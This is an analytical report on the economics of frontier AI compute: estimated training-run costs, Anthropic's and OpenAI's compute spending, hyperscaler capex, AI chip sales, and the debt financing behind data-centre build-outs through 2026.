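The server factor is the price of a complete Nvidia server divided by the price of its eight GPUs bought separately, which is 1.66 for the A100. The network factor is 1.23, because the links between servers make up about 19% of the price of a cluster. Google's TPUs were not for sale, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what they would cost to manufacture and what a GPU of equal speed would sell for, then took a value between the two, about $5,000 per chip.

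The chips then lose value as newer ones offer more speed per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28%, based on Epoch AI's 2023 trend for 32-bit price-performance. The charge for a run is

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity comes on top.

The simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by an hourly cloud price. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below the public prices.

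### One model costed both ways

BLOOM is a good test because its developers published both the computing time and the budget. The table applies the amortised method to the model, assuming that training began a year and a half after the A100 became available, each chip and its share of the server draw up to 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
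| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 with its share of server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value when training began | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.5) | $18,900 |
| Loss of value per hour | $18,900 × 0.14 × ln 10 / 8,760 | $0.69 |
| Electricity per hour (75% of full power, plus 25% for cooling and distribution) | 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 × $0.08 | $0.06 |
| Cost of 1.16 million chip-hours | 1.16 million × $0.75 | about $0.9 million |

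Cottier and colleagues get $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Their cloud estimate is $1.99 million, which implies a rent of $1.71 an hour.

The cloud estimates are about twice the amortised ones on average. The amortised method leaves out the overheads and profit included in rental prices, as well as the cost of chips sitting idle between training runs. A company that owns its chips therefore pays more than the amortised estimate, but probably less than the cloud estimate.

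BLOOM's actual cost was between the cloud and amortised estimates. The project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, both estimates were too low. Meta's training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, while the cloud estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $0.7 million.

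Such errors are normal for this kind of estimate. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anything from $12 million to $160 million. Reducing the assumed rate of depreciation from 0.14 to 0.10 lowers the estimates by only 15% on average. The run uses up a smaller fraction of the chips' value, but this is partly offset because the chips are worth more when training starts.

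### Growth of 2.4-fold a year

Amortised training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The cloud method gives 2.5-fold. The two methods can give similar growth rates but different costs for individual models, because a constant twofold difference in cost does not affect the growth rate. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raises the rate to about threefold.

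AI chips made up 44% of the average cost of a final training run. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's estimated $40 million in March 2023, they will reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The projection that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by then is based on this calculation. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, before counting any error in the GPT-4 estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise sooner, and said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

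The data behind this projection end in 2023, but the same arithmetic works for a newer model, such as Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP), which xAI released in July 2025. Suppose xAI used H100s at 16-bit precision and reached 40% of their top speed. The training would then have taken about 350 million chip-hours. If each H100, with its share of the server and network, cost $35,000, it would lose about $1.29 of value an hour, and electricity would add perhaps 10 cents, for a total of roughly $490 million. Renting the chips at $2 an hour, about the price of a one-year contract in mid-2025, would cost $700 million.

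On the trend from GPT-4, a leading model would have cost about $310 million by that date. Grok 4 was therefore probably somewhat above the trend, though the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the gap between them. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from $490 million, they would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026.

### What the final run leaves out

The cost of the final training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model from scratch, because researchers first test ideas on smaller models, some runs fail, and the finished model still needs fine-tuning and evaluation. There is little evidence on how much this adds. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14% to the computation of its main run. Smaller models took about 63% of the computation in the BLOOM project. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.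 Cottier and colleagues estimate from cases like these that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run, with a median of 2.2.

They also estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff costs, including employees' shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of development, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Without the shares, the staff portion fell to 19% to 33%.

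The staff figures are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on it, and used median pay of $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share partly because Google listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

The cost of GPT-4 therefore depends on what is counted. The final training run cost $40 million in chip depreciation and energy. On the same basis, hardware for its whole development cost $90 million, excluding staff. Buying the cluster outright would have cost about $800 million, which is the relevant figure for a new company that has no chips and can't rent them.

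These figures exclude the cost of training data and the data-centre building. They also exclude the ongoing cost of running the model for customers.

### Larger clusters and longer runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the cost of buying a cluster, using a dataset of about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. The dataset includes systems that had their AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time. The paper's growth rates are based on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

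The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of that growth. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation, doubling about every thirteen months. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 32% a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), close to the rates found in studies of individual chips.

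In March 2025 the largest known system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, Colossus would lose nearly $190 million of its value in a month. A training run that used the whole system for five and a half months would cost a billion dollars in depreciation.

Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. It does include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, which matter most for training costs. Prices are also uncertain, and they expect nine in ten of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the actual cost.

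The computation used to train the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), faster than the clusters did, because training runs also became longer. The speed of companies' clusters, measured at the fastest number format each one supports, grew threefold a year, while the largest training runs became 1.4 times as long each year (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2).

Longer runs also help explain why Cottier and colleagues found faster growth in training costs than Pilz and colleagues found in hardware costs, because a longer run uses up more of a cluster's life. The 2.4-fold rate covers only hardware and energy, so it can't reflect rising staff costs, which Pilz and colleagues give as a second reason. A more likely reason is that the two studies track different machines. Cottier and colleagues looked only at clusters that had trained leading models, and found that the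 cost of buying one grew 2.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also included government systems, which were already large in 2019 and grew more slowly than companies' systems.

If training computation grew 4.2-fold a year and its cost grew 2.4-fold, each dollar bought about 1.75 times as much computation as the year before. That is faster growth than any of the price-performance trends for chips. For models trained on GPUs, whose costs grew about threefold a year, the figure is 1.4, within the usual range. The rough estimates for TPUs may therefore explain much of the difference, although the growth rates come from different sets of models.

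### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Company-wide spending is now better documented than the cost of any one model, mainly because Anthropic has applied to go public and must publish its accounts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from the company's amended filing that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion.

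Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

OpenAI has not published a comparable filing. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure. That implies a little under $17 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI separately expected a cloud bill of more than $15 billion in its *New AI Companies Data Hub*. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, are consistent with these figures. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half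 of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

| Compute spending | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.4 billion | – |
| 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about $17 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion in nine months | $50 billion (planned) |

Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate how Anthropic divided its 2025 computing budget between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI treats as the computing cost of all research and development. Revenue was $4.5 billion and the gross margin was 40%, so the direct costs of serving customers were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Research therefore took about 60% of the computing budget and serving customers took about 40%. This split is approximate because the numbers were Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and direct costs may include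 more than computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly a quarter of its computing budget on serving customers in 2024.

Even the research part pays for much more than final runs. If developing a model still took 2.2 times the computation of its final run, about $1.9 billion of Anthropic's $4.1 billion would have gone to final runs, spread across all the models it was training that year. But the factor of 2.2 comes from models developed from 2020 to 2022 and could be quite different now.

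The two companies' totals are not fully comparable. Both sell their models directly and through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from cloud sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of this revenue and did not pay for the computing. Anthropic's totals therefore include the computing for cloud sales, while OpenAI's totals from before 2026 leave it out.

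Fourfold growth in spending also doesn't mean fourfold growth in computation, especially in a year when the price of renting compute rose. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's compute spending rose by nearly 80% in three months, from about $5.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of that increase paid for higher prices.

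Pay has become a comparatively small part of the total. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock, so staff made up about 15% of its combined spending on staff and computing. Cottier and colleagues found higher percentages, partly because they counted only the cost of developing a model and left out the computing that serves customers.

Both companies plan to spend far more. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo says extend over the next two decades. That would average $45 billion a year, only a little above the current rate, but the payments are unlikely to be even. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Announced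 totals like these are less certain than past spending. For example, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX could be worth up to $45 billion by May 2029, but either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

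## How much is spent on AI hardware, and how much computing power does it buy?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so other companies usually pay for the chips first. The four biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their capital expenditure, or capex, was $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. The four companies spent about $250 billion in all of 2024.

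| | Capex, 2026 Q3 | Rise in a year | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
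| Total | $210 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The forecasts are the companies' own, except for Microsoft's January figure, which is Fitzgerald's estimate. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same third-quarter figures for Alphabet and Microsoft and the same latest forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Alphabet accounted for nearly three-quarters of the year's increase. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

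### Cash, leases and calendars

Companies define capex differently. Some include finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. The company records the value of the asset when the lease begins, although it pays over several years. Others count only the cash they spend on assets in the quarter.

Mixing the two definitions can distort a total. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon's third quarter includes finance leases, but Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for "cash CapEx". The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Subtracting $132 billion for Alphabet, $86 billion for Meta and at most $120 billion for Microsoft leaves at least $177 billion for Amazon. If the $220 billion included leases, Amazon could spend no more than $43 billion in the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Such a drop is unlikely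 for a company that plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If Amazon instead matches its third-quarter spending and the others meet their forecasts, the four will spend roughly $755 billion to $775 billion in 2026, including leases.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers the same four companies plus Oracle. It uses their financial filings to measure each company's capex the same way, as cash spending plus new finance leases. Their combined capex grew 70% a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Extending the trend gave $770 billion for 2026. When Epoch AI published this in February, company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth, but the companies have since raised their plans. The four may now spend about $770 billion in 2026 without Oracle.

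Some projects appear in neither definition until years after construction starts. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The other $33 billion is therefore not in Meta's capex today. Alphabet reported a total of $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

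Fiscal years cause a different kind of error. Microsoft's first quarter runs from July to September. At 70% growth a year, spending rises about 30% in six months, so anyone who mistook that quarter for January to March would be wrong by about 30%. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended in January 2025, so a chart that labels its revenue for that year "2025" is almost a year out of date. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $102 billion in that fiscal year and $111 billion in the next nine months alone.

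### How much of it is for AI?

Capex also covers things other than AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest includes spending on its retail business. Customers also use many of AWS's servers for computing unrelated to AI. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. It expects servers to last six years and data centres between seven and 40, so some of what it buys this year will still be useful long after today's chips have been retired.

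AI chips probably accounted for less than a third of 2025 capex at the five companies in Epoch AI's capex series. Epoch AI's sales data imply that buyers worldwide spent $196 billion on AI chips that year, and the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of it. If they also accounted for 71% of spending on chips, they bought $139 billion worth, or roughly 30% of their capex. The true share is probably lower, because Google and Amazon get their own chips cheaply, so their share of computing power is larger than their share of spending.

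AI spending has probably grown faster than total capex. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, half of it on AI, and raises the total by 70% the next year while keeping its other spending the same. Its AI spending rises from $50 billion to $120 billion, or by 140%. The actual gap depends on how much of the spending was for AI to begin with, which the companies don't report consistently.

### Counting the same chip twice

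Adding chip sellers' revenue to their buyers' capex counts the same chips twice. Nvidia's $111 billion of computing revenue between February and October 2025 came mostly from its customers' capex, and Broadcom's revenue from TPUs is part of Alphabet's capex.

Renting can also lead to double counting. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's capex and Anthropic's computing bill both include the cost of those chips. Adding the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter to the capex of the companies it rents from would therefore count some spending twice.

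To avoid counting the same money twice, a researcher has to measure spending at one point in the chain. Chip revenue most closely tracks the amount of hardware shipped. Capex also includes servers, buildings and power supply. AI developers' bills show what they pay for computing in a given year, including rent on chips that the owner bought several years ago. Since capex records the whole cost at the start and rent spreads it out, capex is much higher than rent when investment is growing quickly, even if every chip eventually earns back its cost.

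### Private investment is a different quantity

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, tracks how much investors put into private AI companies. Writers sometimes quote such totals as "AI investment" alongside capex, but the two measure different things. For example, none of Alphabet's $51 billion of third-quarter capex would count as private investment in AI start-ups, because Alphabet is a public company.

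The deals that Chittum lists on one day in October 2026 show what goes into data on private AI investment. Bites, which makes AI-powered video training for staff, and Opentrons, which makes laboratory robots and AI software, each raised $40 million. Anyone compiling the data has to decide whether Opentrons counts as an AI company. Both companies can spend the money on things other than chips, such as salaries or advertising, and may take years to spend it.

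These series are useful for comparing countries and kinds of business, and for seeing what investors expect to succeed, but they are a poor measure of computing. If Anthropic goes public, for example, the money it raises afterwards will no longer count as private investment. Some money may also be counted in both private investment and capex. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up that then rents chips from it, the $1 billion counts as private investment, and the chips count in the cloud company's capex.

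### From company accounts to a count of chips

To estimate how much computing power AI spending buys, researchers need to know how many chips of each kind companies have sold. Chip makers seldom publish this, so Epoch AI estimates it, as described in the *Methodology* for its chip sales data (last updated November 2026).

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its computing revenue every quarter. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among Nvidia's chips using what executives told investors, and divides each amount by an estimated price. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from its new Blackwell chips. At about $37,000 each, that is roughly 297,000 chips. About two-thirds of Nvidia's quarter fell in 2024, so around 198,000 chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch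 AI's full calculation gives 201,000. Each has the 8-bit speed of about 2.5 H100s, so the 201,000 chips are roughly 508,000 H100-equivalents.

For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal year 2025, about 65% of it from custom processors and the rest from networking chips. Google accounted for roughly 90% of the custom processor revenue, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the chip's parts. It also checked the $12 billion against the growth of Alphabet's capex, so the chip data and the capex series are not wholly independent.

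The data are weaker for other makers. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 800,000 of its main AI chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, but that may cover only chips made entirely in China. The data leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips and those of several smaller companies.

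Company disclosures occasionally provide a test of the method. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.5 million, about 15% fewer. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was less accurate. Working mainly from evidence about Amazon's data centres, it estimated 2.5 million, but in February 2026 Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, while most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in each direction.

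### New chips and the total stock

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth shows some signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that these are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

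The total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, even during that lull. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and that the average chip was about 20% more powerful. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of what all makers sold in the last quarter of 2025.

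In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. It described this as growth in the total computing capacity available, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales rather than to the total sold so far. The seven-month and nine-month figures therefore measure the same thing over different periods. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year, so the surge of 2023 is enough to explain the difference.

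The total stock grows at a different rate from sales whenever sales growth changes. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled that year, and the capacity added was 2.7 times that added in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 rows below are calculated from these three rounded numbers. The last two rows assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

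| | Sold in the year (H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year-end | Growth of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 4.9 million | 6.7 million | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 13.3 million | 20 million | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6-fold |

After a surge in sales, the stock of computing power grows faster than sales for a while because it starts from a small base. If sales then grow steadily, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to match theirs. Epoch AI earlier found that the stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips alone had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

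Some of the stock is not yet running, because chip makers can record a sale before the customer takes delivery, and the customer then has to install the hardware. CoreWeave needed about three months for this in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. If chips go into service one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, compared with 12 million if it takes two quarters. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

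World capacity is also a poor guide to what any one AI developer can use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the capacity in operation. OpenAI's share was growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The rest of the world's chips serve other cloud customers, smaller AI companies and programs such as those that choose posts and ads on Meta's sites.

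### More money or better chips?

Epoch AI's quarterly table gives both the money spent on AI chips and the average computing speed that each dollar bought. In 2025 dollars, chip spending rose 1.63-fold, from $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, and speed per dollar rose by 91%. Buyers therefore got about 3.1 times as much computing speed as the year before (1.63 × 1.91). On a logarithmic scale, the increase in spending accounts for 43% of that growth (ln 1.63 / (ln 1.63 + ln 1.91) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.65)).

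| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in spending | 3.1-fold | 1.63-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Growth in speed per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold | 2.35-fold |
| Growth in computation sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 11.8-fold |
| Share of growth due to money | 85% | 43% | 65% |

The relative contributions of higher spending and better hardware changed a great deal from one year to the next. In 2024 buyers spent three times as much as the year before, mostly on the same H100s. The growth in 2024 is somewhat overstated, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in that year. In 2025 spending grew more slowly, but Blackwell chips gave buyers more computing power per dollar. Over both years, higher spending accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in computing power, close to the 70% implied by the long-run rates that Genewein and colleagues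 use. A forecast based on either year alone would misjudge how much growth depends on budgets.

The table shows computation sold growing 3.1-fold in 2025, compared with 2.7-fold in Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, which is based on the same sales data. Most of the gap comes from the GB300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which counts in the table but not in H100-equivalents. If the GB300 is scored at 8 bits, speed per dollar rises by 67% instead of 91%, and computation sold rises 2.7-fold, with higher spending and better chips contributing about equally.

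The $120 billion spent on AI chips alone in 2024 bought about 5 million H100-equivalents, measured by computing power at 8 bits. Each cost roughly $24,000 in 2024 and about $15,000 in 2025, below the $26,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an actual H100.

Some of the improvement in speed per dollar came from buyers choosing cheaper suppliers. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 7% of spending in 2025, up from 2% the year before, and provided 18% of the computing speed. Without these two chips, speed per dollar would have risen by 81% instead of 91%, so Blackwell accounts for most of the gain.

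The spending figures are more reliable than the computing figures, at least for Nvidia, because the number of chips depends on an estimated price. If Huang's count of three million Blackwell chips is right and Epoch AI's price was too high, buyers got about 18% more Blackwell chips for the same money. Computation sold would then have grown about 3.4-fold in 2025 instead of 3.1-fold, with all of the difference attributed to better chips.

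Company capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that speed per dollar has improved about 47% a year, close to the 49% that Epoch AI found from chip prices. This is only a rough check on the longer trend, and the match is partly luck, because capex includes buildings and ordinary servers and the two trends start a year apart. On these figures, higher spending accounts for 58% of the growth in new computing power.

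## How long can spending and chip performance keep growing at these rates?

Until 2026, the largest buyers of AI hardware could pay for it out of what their businesses earned. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that, on existing trends, they would no longer be able to do so from around the third quarter of the year. The buyers' third-quarter accounts support this projection.

### Capex overtakes cash flow

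Epoch AI compared the total quarterly operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their total cash capex. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment, and cash capex excludes new finance leases. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate to each total from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, to the first quarter of 2026. Cash flow grew 23% a year and capex 70%. The time until they meet is

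years to crossing = ln(cash flow / capex) / (ln 1.70 − ln 1.23)

The denominator is 0.324, so if capex is 80% of cash flow, it catches up in about eight months. The estimated date when capex overtakes cash flow ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on which quarter between early 2022 and mid-2023 the cash-flow fit starts in. Adjusting for seasonality moves the estimate about a quarter later, mainly because Amazon takes in so much cash before Christmas.

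The table compares the forecast with the companies' results. Results for four of the companies were collected in 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Oracle's figure covers June to August and comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| | Free cash flow, 2026 Q3 | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | about mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 2027 Q1 |
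| Oracle | −$5.4 billion | already crossed |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | 2027 Q3 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | 2028 Q3 |
| Total | −$31.5 billion | 2026 Q3 |

*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies had $556.9 billion in capex and $542.9 billion in cash flow over the first nine months of 2026. Capex had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. The nine-month deficit of $14 billion is smaller than the third-quarter deficit, so the companies still had a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half.

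The forecast was right about the total but wrong about the pace. 李 (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*, reports that cash flow rose 29% from a year earlier while capex doubled, so both grew faster than the trend. Capex exceeded operating cash flow three quarters earlier than forecast at Alphabet, where free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter, and a year earlier than forecast at Meta. Alphabet's third quarter included a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but without it free cash flow would still have been about −$3.9 billion.

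A company can be profitable with negative free cash flow, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter, although over twelve months it had spent $42.4 billion more than it took in. But once free cash flow is negative, any further growth in capex has to be funded by savings, lenders or shareholders. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US dollar bond sale since 2017. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

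The companies also cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. This freed $68 billion for other uses, but they can't make the same cut again.

Operating cash flow can include something close to borrowing. Oracle's operating cash flow was $23.1 billion (capex of $28.5 billion plus free cash flow of −$5.4 billion), more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance for computing that Oracle still owes them.

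### Will lenders cover the difference?

The gap between capex and cash flow is small so far, but on these trends it would grow quickly. Suppose both are $750 billion in 2026, a little above the pace of the first nine months. If capex then grows 70% a year and cash flow grows 23%, the companies would need about $350 billion of outside money in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.3 trillion in 2029.

Debt is one way to raise such sums, as Anthropic's suppliers and lenders have shown. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's plan to build computing capacity in the United States. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and lenders agreed to much of the debt before that revenue rose sharply.

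About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Lenders led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages provide the money to a company set up only for this deal, which buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and Broadcom covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed.

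| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more for the B debt than for A2. The guarantee is worth at most that much to them, because A2 lenders are also repaid first. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to limit leading AI developers.

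The deal is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing laboratory, but weaker evidence that they can do so at twenty times the scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. Broadcom's guarantee on the first deal is reportedly capped at $29 billion. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts could require up to $580 billion of guarantees from a company that earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because each guarantee shrinks as Anthropic pays. But a fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's income, the resale value of the equipment and Broadcom's sales at the same time, so Broadcom would be least able to honor its guarantees when lenders needed them.

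Some borrowers are already in a weaker position. Oracle owes $125 billion and has less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger rivals (凤凰网, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元*, 2026). *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a London research firm projects a $600 billion funding gap. The Information's report on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the main bottleneck. Those three companies rent out chips and have to raise the money to buy them, so a shortage of capital would probably limit them sooner than it would Microsoft.

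Stock market reactions have been mixed. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% in a day. A JPMorgan specialist whom Ehsan quotes thinks investors care much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. That attitude may not last, because most of the cost of the new data centres has not yet been deducted from earnings.

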